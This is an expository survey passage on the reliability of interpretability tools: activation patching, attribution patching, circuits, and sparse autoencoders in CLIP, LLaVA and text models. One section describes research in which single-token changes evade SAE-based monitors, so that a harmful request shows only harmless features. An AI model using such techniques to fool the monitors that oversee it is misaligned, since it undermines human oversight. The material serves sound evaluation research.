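A head's output can carry several pieces of information at once, so researchers sometimes patch a single direction within an activation instead of the whole activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching a single direction can make a component appear to carry information that the model doesn't get from it. The experiments used only text models.

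The two-number activation from the probe example illustrates the problem. It is (1, 0) for the red bus and (−1, 0) for the blue bus. The first number records the colour, but the rest of the model does not use it. The second number can push the answer towards "red", but it is 0 for both pictures. The model gets the colour from another component.

Now suppose a researcher patches along the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71). The software measures how far each activation extends along v and moves the blue-bus activation by the difference:

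- The red bus extends 1 × 0.71 = 0.71 along v, and the blue bus extends −0.71, so the difference is 1.41.
- The patched activation is (−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), which is about (0, 1).

The second number is now 1, a value that neither picture produced, and the answer moves towards "red". The researcher could easily conclude that v is where the model stores colour. But replacing the whole activation would give (1, 0), which keeps the second number at 0 and doesn't change the answer. Patching either number alone would also leave the answer unchanged.

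Makelov and colleagues used software to find such a direction in a task where a model has to complete a sentence with the right name. Patching the direction changed the answer, even though it was in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task, according to an earlier analysis. They found a similar effect in factual recall, which may explain why researchers can change a fact that a model states by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

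It is debatable whether to call this an illusion. Makelov and colleagues give an equivalent description in which the component does carry the colour, along two directions whose effects cancel. In the example, these are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The colour raises the second number through one direction and lowers it by the same amount through the other, so patching only one of them stops their effects from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that models would contain such cancelling pairs in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components, so they regard at least some of these directions as illusory.

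The numbers and the practical problem are the same under both descriptions, because the patch creates an effect that the component doesn't have in normal operation. Patching the whole component as well is a useful check. If the direction has a large effect and the whole component has almost none, the direction is poor evidence of where the model gets its information. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction for the same name task and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They consider the illusion less likely when patching the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

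The algebra is not specific to text, and MLLMs also contain MLP layers with many ignored directions. A search for the direction that encodes "red" in an MLLM could produce the same error.

### When the gradient shortcut fails

Patching every component separately takes a run for each one, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from a gradient. If δ is the difference between the clean and corrupted activations of a component, the estimate is:

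estimated effect = (gradient of M at the corrupted activation) · δ

This estimate is exact if M changes linearly. When M levels off, the estimate fails for the same reason that input × gradient failed in the earlier toy model.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the size and source of attribution patching's error in text models with up to 9 billion parameters. Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the change, and little came from the component itself. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times the component's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so corrections based only on the component's curvature made the estimates worse.

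Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor series, ½ δᵀHδ, where H describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. For large differences, they split δ into several smaller steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error for the five attention heads or other components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Shortcut | One correction | Five steps |
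|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, recalling a fact | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

According to the paper's text, one correction reduces this error by 72 to 90% for attention heads, but in the main results the reduction exceeds 70% for only one of 14 combinations of model and task. The correction also helps least on factual recall, where the errors are largest. Integrated gradients, with ten points between the two activations, left the error for Pythia-410M at 63.9%. With enough points, the method should give the exact effect, so either ten are far too few or something other than curvature causes the mismatch.

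Errors of this size can change which components a study reports. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by its true effect on the name task but 27th by the shortcut's estimate, which was too low by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also offer a warning score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, but only about a third of those had errors that large. The score is useful for deciding which components to patch in full, but a flag alone doesn't mean an estimate is wrong.

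The shortcut may be less accurate for images because editing a bus changes many visual tokens at once, and estimates from a single gradient generally get worse as changes get larger. The study focused on changes to single tokens and doesn't report the errors or the warning score for an MLLM.

### Circuits that differ with the input

Researchers who find different circuits for different inputs often conclude that the model handles those inputs differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this inference with a copying task. The model is given a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, then A B C again, and must produce D. They made four versions with words from different frequency bands, from less common to very common, and a fifth that sampled words according to their frequency. They extracted 75 circuits from five text-only Pythia models, using three samples of each version.

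Bayat Makou and colleagues used software that extracted a circuit by checking the connections between components and dropping those that barely changed the output when corrupted. The circuits differed between word-frequency bands, and those for less common words were systematically larger. Even so, each circuit worked about as well on the other bands as on its own. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the extraction with new words from the same band also produced different circuits.

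A test may find no difference because it is insensitive. To check for this, the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or answering from memory. In six models where direct tests had confirmed that the rules used different components, the same procedure detected the difference. In the copying task, it could still miss accuracy differences below roughly 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. The study varied only how common the words were, so other inputs may produce real specialisation.

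If researchers found separate circuits for photographs and drawings in an MLLM, they would therefore have to run each circuit on the other type of image before concluding that the model processes the two differently.

They would also have to keep only each circuit's own connections. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from a selected component, including those the extraction had dropped. In the copying task, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid that differently wired circuits did the same job.

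Even when the connections are right, the score researchers use to choose between circuits can rank the worse one higher. To test a circuit, they replace the signals from the rest of the model, which gives the circuit's components unusual inputs. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size in text models, replacing those signals with ones from another prompt, an average over many prompts, or zeros. They recorded how often the circuit with output probabilities closer to the full model's was worse at reproducing the full model's behaviour on new prompts.

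| Task | Another prompt | Average | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Completing a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Completing an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

Geng and colleagues made these circuits by altering known ones. Among circuits from four automatic extraction methods, choosing by the score gave the worse one in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, even with signals from another prompt.

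Geng and colleagues' reference measure tests behaviour on new prompts but still replaces the outside signals with ones from another prompt. This favours scores based on the same kind of replacement, so replacing signals with zeros may be less bad than the table suggests. The reversals in the first column are harder to dismiss, although some arise because the score compares probabilities while the reference measure compares answers. In a further experiment, restoring some of the full model's own signals reversed 96 of 100 wrong choices. They had picked those 100 from the most persistent cases, so the result supports their explanation for such cases but doesn't show how often it applies.

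## Experiments on sparse autoencoders

Circuits consist of parts that the model already has, such as attention heads, and one part often has several functions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead describe the model's activations with learned features, each meant to represent one concept. Researchers have labelled such features in CLIP and used them to change LLaVA-1.5's output. But retraining an SAE on the same data can produce different features, and in text models, changing one token can switch features on or off.

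### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE reads one activation vector v at a time, such as the vector for an image patch. Its encoder turns v into a list of feature activations a, and its decoder tries to rebuild v from that list:

a = ReLU(E(v − b))

v̂ = Da + b

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, a vector of the same length as v. The reconstruction v̂ adds up these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. In the simplest version, training lowers this loss:

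loss = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes every active feature costly, and λ sets how costly.

Suppose v has only two numbers, b is zero, and the dictionary has three features: "bus" with direction (1, 0), "red" with (0, 1) and "snow" with (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions. For v = (2, 1), the raw scores are 2 for bus, 1 for red and −2 for snow, and ReLU turns the last into 0. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1), which equals v. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 3 = 0.300. If the two activations were 1.95 and 0.95, the error would be 0.005 and the penalty 0.290, totalling 0.295. Because of the penalty, the loss is therefore lower when the activations are slightly too small. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k highest activations. With k = 1, only "bus" would remain active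 and the reconstruction would be (2, 0).

Real dictionaries are far larger. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) turned vectors of 768 numbers into 49,152 features. The reconstructions also lose information. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) limited a CLIP SAE to 20 active features per picture and recovered 66.8% of the variance in the activations, so someone who reads only the features misses about a third of it.

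### How features get their labels

Training produces features without names, so Pach and colleagues name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly. They call feature 39 "pencil" because its top images show pencils. This label describes only the strongest activations. The feature might also respond weakly to thousands of pictures of other thin objects, which the top images would not reveal.

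Joseph and colleagues instead force a feature to a high value and record which of 5,000 words CLIP then matches to the picture. The resulting label describes how the feature affects the output, which may differ from what activates the feature.

For text models, a language model can write the label after reading passages that activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored such labels by how well a model could use them to tell 100 passages that activate the feature from 100 that don't. The average score was 0.72, and guessing would score about 0.5, so a typical label is informative but falls well short of defining the feature.

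### Steering LLaVA through CLIP

LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's image encoder, so an SAE trained on that encoder can be inserted between the encoder and the connector. A researcher then lists the active features for each image patch. The list shows what the encoder passes on but, like a probe, doesn't show what the language model uses.

Pach and colleagues steer the model by encoding each patch vector, setting one chosen feature to a fixed value in every patch, and decoding the result. The connector and the language model then process the altered vectors as usual. When given a blank white image and asked for a short love poem, LLaVA wrote more about pencils as the value of feature 39 rose. Pushing a "knife" feature below zero made LLaVA stop mentioning the knives in a photograph, though it still described the cutting board and the strawberries.

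The study also measured the effect across many features. LLaVA described each picture in one word, and CLIP scored how well the word matched the steered feature's top images. For the white image, steering 1,000 features in turn raised the average score from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of images and class names scored 0.185, and correct pairs scored 0.283. The study calls this a 22% improvement relative to that range, but 22% is the increase relative to the starting score of 0.212. Within the range, steering moved the score from 28% of the way up to 76%, a much stronger result.

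The random pairs also help to rule out the possibility that steering merely makes LLaVA name an arbitrary object, which would score about 0.185. However, the 1,000 features were the first in the dictionary, and they are probably broader and more influential than most, because this type of SAE, called a Matryoshka SAE, is trained to reconstruct the activation from its first features without the rest. Setting a feature to 100 in every patch is also artificial, since an object such as a pencil rarely appears in every part of a photograph. Like the patched directions that Makelov and colleagues studied, a feature forced to such a value can have an effect that it lacks in normal use. The experiments therefore show that a feature can control the answer, but not that it produced LLaVA's answer about an ordinary photograph.

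### Whether a feature stands for one thing

Pach and colleagues propose a monosemanticity score, which is high if the images that activate a feature look alike. They rescale the feature's activations to run from 0 to 1, and use a separate image encoder, DINOv2, to measure the similarity of every pair of images. If rₙₘ is the product of the rescaled activations for images n and m, and sₙₘ is their similarity, the score is a weighted average:

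score = Σ rₙₘ sₙₘ / Σ rₙₘ

Suppose a feature's rescaled activations are 1.0 and 0.8 for two parrots and 0.1 for a ruler. The parrots have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler. The score is the average similarity weighted by the product of each pair's activations, which is (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.08 × 0.1) / 0.98, or 0.75. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, which would give 0.25 here and nearly zero for any feature that is inactive on most images. Since the reported scores go up to 1.00, they must come from the weighted average.

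In a test of whether people agree with the score, 71 participants saw the top 16 images for each of two features and chose the set that looked more focused on the same thing. Across 1,000 questions, the majority chose the higher-scoring feature 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the scores were within 0.1 of each other and 93.5% when they were 0.8 to 0.9 apart. The score is therefore a good stand-in for human judgement of whether images look alike, which is a form of plausibility.

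The comparison with CLIP's own neurons is less convincing than the scores suggest. In every layer tested, the best original neuron scored 0.01 and the best SAE feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00. An original neuron takes positive and negative values, so rescaling places a typical image near the middle of the range, and the image still counts toward the average. An SAE feature is exactly 0 for most images, so those images drop out of the average. The original neurons could score close to zero for this reason alone, even if their top images all showed parrots.

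The best score in a dictionary also tends to rise with the number of features, because one near-perfect feature is enough to raise it. Scores across the whole dictionary rose until the SAE had four times as many features as the layer had neurons, then fell. At the widest setting, 64 times, the best feature scored 1.00, but the typical feature scored lower than in a dictionary the same size as the layer.

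### Steerable features and spurious cues in CLIP

Joseph and colleagues tested how precisely features control CLIP's output. Their steerability score is close to 1 if forcing a feature to a high value puts all the probability on one word, about 0.5 if it splits the probability between two words, and about 0.1 if it spreads it over ten. In the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features (11%) scored above 0.1, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to one word. In the deeper layers, typically 10 to 15% of features scored above 0.1.

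By this measure, 85 to 90% of features have no precise effect on the output. They may be irrelevant to it, work only in combination with others, or stand for something that none of the 5,000 words describes. A high score doesn't guarantee a clear meaning either. Joseph and colleagues note that a feature could promote "carrot" and "organization" equally and still score well.

A similar share of CLIP's own neurons is steerable, so the SAE's advantage comes from its size. A quarter of the SAE's features (about 12,300) gave access to about 550 words, while a quarter of CLIP's neurons (192) gave access to about 50. Neurons therefore gave access to more words per unit than features did.

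Joseph and colleagues also used features to remove misleading cues. When CLIP classifies the gender of celebrities in CelebA photographs, blonde hair affects the result. They found the features that were more active for blonde people and set them to zero. In the best of 12 layers, this raised accuracy for the worst-classified group from 77.8% to 81.1% without lowering overall accuracy. Zeroing neurons chosen in the same way raised that group's accuracy to at most 78.9%. All the published percentages would fit a group of 180 pictures, and in that case the gain from zeroing features was six more pictures classified correctly.

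On Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, accuracy for the worst group rose from 22.4% to 24.6%. With a looser setting that allowed losses of up to 4% in the other groups, worst-group accuracy reached 86.7% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds. Features for water and land evidently capture part of the background cue, but CLIP still misclassified most of the birds affected by it.

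Results were better for typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word, such as "tiger", on a picture of something else. Joseph and colleagues removed 495 features that respond to such writing, about 1% of the dictionary, and compared this method with Defense-Prefix, an earlier defence that alters the text side of CLIP. The table shows accuracy on three sets of attacked pictures.

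| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| SAE features removed | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Removing the features improved results on all three sets and lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by only 0.7 percentage points. Used alone, it beat the earlier defence on only one set, by 0.01. The improvements are good evidence that those features, as a group, represent writing in the image that would otherwise affect CLIP's output. The same removal might work less well in an MLLM, because users also expect an MLLM to read road signs and documents.

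### Whether a second training run finds the same features

The random seed sets the numbers from which a neural network's training starts. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. Because the order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, they used an algorithm to match the two SAEs' features so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were matched to the same feature in the other SAE, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

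The SAEs shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M, a small text model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features. Even with nine SAEs trained for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. The 0.7 threshold is fairly lenient, so it doesn't explain these low figures. It allows matching features to point about 45 degrees apart, at which half of each direction's squared length is perpendicular to the other direction.

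*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that SAE training on a text model was robust across two seeds. Dictionary type and size may explain much of the difference. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs trained with the sparsity penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, that larger dictionaries agreed less, and that longer training increased agreement.

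In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this more precisely with 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a match for it, and unstable if at most 5% did. In the table, explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE type (active features) | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
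|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty (62) | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (64) | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (58) | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK (64) | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable type therefore loses the most information. With TopK, an average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, compared with 42% for Pythia. Gerasimov and colleagues used a dictionary half the size and compared only decoder directions, so their test was easier to pass. Even after training on ten billion tokens, about 8% of features were still unstable.

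For vision, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained each dictionary four times on DINOv2, an image encoder with no text side. They paired up the features and averaged the cosine similarities:

| SAE type | Agreement between runs | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| TopK | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU | 0.539 | 89.9% |
| Relaxed archetypal | 0.927 | 89.3% |

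They interpret a value near 0.5 as meaning that about half the concepts remain in the next run and half are new. The average alone doesn't show this, because it would also be about 0.5 if every feature only half resembled its match in the next run. They also report instability in other vision models, including SigLIP, an image–text model similar to CLIP.

The archetypal SAE requires each feature to be a weighted average of 32,000 cluster centres, computed from real activations. The relaxed version allows a small deviation. This gave much better agreement between runs with almost no loss in reconstruction quality, but some of the improvement may come from how the features are initialised. In the published pseudocode, each feature starts as one of the cluster centres instead of a random direction, so runs that share the centres also start with the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose point out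 a similar problem in another group's study, which matched features across the layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed.

A further test by Fel and colleagues suggests that the archetypal features are better as well as more stable. They made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether the dictionary had a feature that indicated each object's presence. On SigLIP, the relaxed archetypal SAE averaged 95.9% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the TopK SAE. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the size of the set, so the TopK result is weaker than it looks.

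### What a label is worth if another run lacks the feature

Paulo and Belrose describe a feature that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865, well above average. Its closest match in the second run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. The first label accurately describes when its feature is active, but it does not show that the model has a separate unit for such citations, because the second SAE represented the same activations without a feature for them.

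Two dictionaries can describe the same information with different features. Suppose a model stores an object's position in a picture as two numbers, one horizontal and one vertical. One dictionary might divide the possible positions into "left", "right", "top" and "bottom", and another into "top left", "top right", "bottom left" and "bottom right".

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that this accounts for many unstable features. In GPT-2, the unstable features from one run spanned nearly the same subspace as those from other runs. In an artificial dataset where 20 true features shared a two-dimensional plane, the features that SAEs learned for that plane reappeared in only about 25% of runs, while features outside it reappeared almost every time. The artificial case shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features. The GPT-2 evidence is weaker, because the unstable features effectively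 spanned around 60% of the layer's dimensions, and two runs could share such a large subspace even if their features had little else in common.

The unstable features mattered little on average. Removing unstable features did less damage to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features, compared with 11.3% for stable ones, and GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy using only their labels.

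This shouldn't reassure an auditor too much. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, and an average over ordinary text gives little weight to rare cases. A dangerous behaviour might also be rare, and a feature that matters only then could appear unimportant on this test. The absence of a "deception" feature from one dictionary also doesn't show that the model has no such representation, since another run might have produced the feature.

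Repeating the training shows how often each feature reappears, and an auditor could publish that rate beside the feature's label. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the features that reappeared most often across runs. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed activations about as well as a standard SAE. The steering studies on CLIP and LLaVA would also benefit from repeated training. An intervention can show that the "pencil" feature works, but another training run would show whether it is the usual way to represent pencils or one of several.

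### Changing one token

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) kept the dictionary fixed and changed the input, rather than testing the dictionary by retraining. They had in mind the adversarial settings that Bordt and colleagues describe. For example, a user might word a harmful request so that a monitor reading the SAE detects only harmless features.

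The experiments used the text models Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B. For each combination of dataset, model and SAE, Li and colleagues chose 200 pairs of unrelated texts, such as a harmful instruction and a harmless one. They replaced one token of the first text, or added one at the end, choosing the new token to cause as much change as possible. They repeated this for each position and averaged the results, so the figures don't depend on finding the most vulnerable word.

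They measured the overlap between the features most active before and after the change. If 100 features count as active, an overlap of 70% means that 70 of them are still in the top 100 after the change. Changing one token reduced the overlap with the original text to roughly 20 to 30%. When the aim was to imitate the unrelated text, changing one token nearly doubled the overlap with that text.

Individual features were also easy to manipulate. Li and colleagues could switch more than 60% of the selected features on or off, and about 90% when they only tried to switch them off. They consistently failed only when they tried to switch on features with the lowest activation, many of which probably never become active on any text.

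Harmless changes had a smaller effect. GPT-4.1-mini produced 50 variants of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, between 66.2% and 73.4% of the most active features stayed the same, depending on the model and SAE, and none of the individually selected features switched on or off. A monitor that tracks one strongly active feature may therefore still work after ordinary rewording, but a complete list of active features would change noticeably.

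### Whether the model or the dictionary changed

Li and colleagues conclude that their changes altered the SAE's description "without notably affecting the base LLM's activations". Their test does not support a claim this strong. An SAE always gives the same output for the same activation, so its features can change only if the model's activations have changed. The relevant question is whether the features changed out of proportion to the change in the activations.

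To check, they trained a probe on the model's activations for each dataset to detect one broad property, such as whether the text was harmful. Each probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. After the attack, the share of texts in which it missed the property rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The broad property therefore survived, but the probes did not test for other changes in meaning. For example, if an attack adds "football" to a business headline, the headline is still about business, and a new football feature would be correct.

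Most of the texts were also only 5 to 30 tokens long, so one token could account for much of the meaning. The synonym test is better evidence of instability because a synonym should leave the meaning almost unchanged. Even so, a stricter version of it would compare how far the activations moved with how much the features changed, and check that the model's next-word probabilities stayed about the same.

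### What carries over to images

A brief search found no version of this test for SAEs on CLIP or an MLLM, only related experiments that address different questions. The test would involve altering a photograph slightly, keeping only cases where the model's output stayed the same, and counting how many features changed.

In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE in which some units have fixed meanings, such as "beard", learned from labels and outlines that other models supplied. They applied it to a ResNet-18 classifier and to a ViT-B/32 encoder trained on image–text pairs, and altered the pictures to make the models fail. Both the concept scores and the predictions changed. On ImageNet, the ViT encoder's accuracy on the altered pictures was 11.8%, so the new scores may correctly reflect that the model now detects something else in them. The concept scores also helped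 to identify altered pictures. For this encoder, a detector based on how uncertain the scores were separated altered from unaltered ImageNet pictures with a score of 0.948, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compares SAE features in a vision-language model on ordinary ImageNet images and on naturally confusing ones, including images with misleading text. Narrow, rarely active features were more common on the confusing images. Because the two sets contain different images, the comparison doesn't show how the features for a single image change when that image is slightly altered.

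One part of the text result should carry over, because any SAE has a cut-off between active and inactive features. If a TopK SAE keeps 20 features and the 20th and 21st have activations of 0.51 and 0.50, a tiny change in the patch vector can swap them. Strong features are much less likely to drop out. An overlap score that counts all active features equally will therefore make the description look less stable than its main features are. This may matter more for CLIP, where Joseph and colleagues found 300 to 700 active features per patch in their ReLU SAEs, compared with 20 to 50 per token in SAEs for GPT-2.

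The size of the effect on text can't be used to predict its size on images. Li and colleagues analysed one vector at the end of a short text, while an SAE on LLaVA's image encoder processes 576 patch vectors, and a feature that disappears from one patch may remain in its neighbours. However, an attacker can adjust every pixel by a tiny amount, which allows finer control than replacing a token. The X-Shift attack on CLIP's heat maps shifts patch vectors in this way, and an SAE that processes those vectors could be open to a similar attack. The language model in an MLLM would need a separate test with its own SAE, since its activations depend on the question as well as the picture.

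## Mathematical and statistical limits

Every experiment so far depended on a particular model, dataset and way of changing the input, but some limits on explanations are more general. In a network with only a few neurons, researchers can list every possible circuit and count how many pass the usual tests. A proof can cover all attribution methods with certain properties, including methods not yet built. Running a tool on an untrained network shows how good its results look when the network has learned nothing.

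### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to compute Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Méloux and colleagues tested both main strategies of mechanistic interpretability on a network that computes XOR. The first strategy is to find a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour, then work out what each of its neurons computes. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations as a set of logic gates such as AND and OR, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The second strategy is to start with a candidate formula and look for the neurons that carry it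 out. They tried two formulas for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each formula. In another XOR network, they checked all 56 formulas up to a certain length, and four matched.

A smaller, hypothetical network shows how one circuit can be interpreted in two ways. It has two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, and outputs 3h₁ − 2h₂.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
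| One is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

In one reading, h₁ computes OR (it is above 0.5 when at least one input is 1) and h₂ computes AND (it is above 2 when both are 1). The output is 1 when OR is true and AND is false. The other reading swaps the roles, so h₂ above 0.5 means OR and h₁ above 1.5 means AND. Both readings give the correct output in every row.

Activation patching can distinguish between the two readings. If a researcher copies h₁ from the run where both inputs are 0 into a run where one input is 1, the output becomes 3 × 0 − 2 × 1 = −2, which counts as 0. The first reading predicts this change because OR has become false. The second predicts no change because AND was false in both runs, so the result rules it out. However, all 159 matches that Méloux and colleagues found in their second search of the XOR network had passed this kind of test.

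The totals overstate the number of different explanations. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one connection or carry out the same formula with different neurons. But the tests also failed to distinguish between different formulas, and keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

### What this implies for an MLLM

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 readings in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 matches in the second. The first search covered only the sparser circuits, so its totals are too low. Training one network on several functions reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. An MLLM performs far more tasks, which may rule out some explanations, but it also has far more components in which others could be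 found.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. This is weak evidence about the effect of scale, because the part they searched was barely bigger than the XOR network.

The study shows that an explanation can pass the standard tests perfectly without being the only one. It cannot show how many explanations an MLLM has, because nobody can list all the circuits in one. Results from larger models are consistent with a model having more than one explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues got different circuits from text models when they repeated the extraction with new words, and LLaVA-1.5 lost little accuracy when Wang and colleagues removed its ten most helpful heads.

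Méloux and colleagues accept that several explanations may be fine if a user only needs to predict or control the model. That holds for tested inputs, but two explanations that lead to the same predictions for every tested photograph can lead to opposite ones for a new photograph, and the tests give no reason to prefer either explanation.

### An impossibility theorem for attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's score (or the average baseline score, if there are several). Linearity applies when the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each input. Each input then gets the same attribution as it would if its function were the whole model. Integrated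 gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

Users often take a positive attribution for "red" to mean that more red would raise the score. The following invented models have a single input, the amount of red, which is 0 in the baseline and 0.5 in the actual picture.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
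| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 in all three models. But adding red raises the score in model A, lowers it in model B (where the score peaked just before 0.5), and has no effect in model C.

The theorem turns this into a statement about any rule for choosing between two behaviours near the picture, such as "more red raises the score" and "more red lowers it", using only the attribution. Specificity is the rule's chance of being right when the first behaviour is true, and sensitivity is its chance when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Then:

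specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the baseline lies outside that range, as a black picture usually does. It also assumes that the set of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the picture with linear behaviour elsewhere, which Bilodeau and colleagues show is true of moderately sized neural networks. Whatever a model does near the picture, changing its behaviour further away can then give the input any attribution. Two models with opposite behaviour can therefore have the same attribution, and a rule that uses only the attribution cannot distinguish them.

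This theorem concerns the worst case. Training might rarely produce models like B, and integrated gradients might usually be right about an MLLM, but completeness and linearity do not guarantee this. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved an average-case result for a family of simple curves, in which the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time.

In their experiments on trained networks, SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing on almost all of the eight datasets. Simpler methods such as gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. The image test was harsher than normal use because it treated single pixels as features and measured what happened when one changed slightly, while most users look at whole regions of a heat map. But the theorem also extends to groups of inputs, including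 image patches.

### What escapes the theorem

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because each contribution is the same near the picture and far from it. It also doesn't apply to gradients when the change is small enough. At 0.5, the gradients of models A, B and C are 1, −2 and 0, which give the right answers for small changes but could be wrong about a larger one. The theorem doesn't cover methods that lack completeness or linearity, such as Grad-CAM, but that isn't evidence that they are reliable.

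Running the model again also works. Suppose its output cannot change faster than some rate L, and the question is whether the output ever moves by more than ε when one input varies by up to r. The user tries n random values of the input and answers yes if any of them moves the output that far. This never gives a false alarm, and it catches a real effect with a probability of at least:

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lr))ⁿ

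If 2ε/(Lr) is 0.1, 22 runs are enough for a 90% chance. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues' example with ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs, and a single patch in LLaVA-1.5 contains 588 colour values. Testing one particular change takes far fewer runs. To find out whether the answer would be different if the bus were blue, a researcher needs a good edit and one more run, or several if the model's answers vary.

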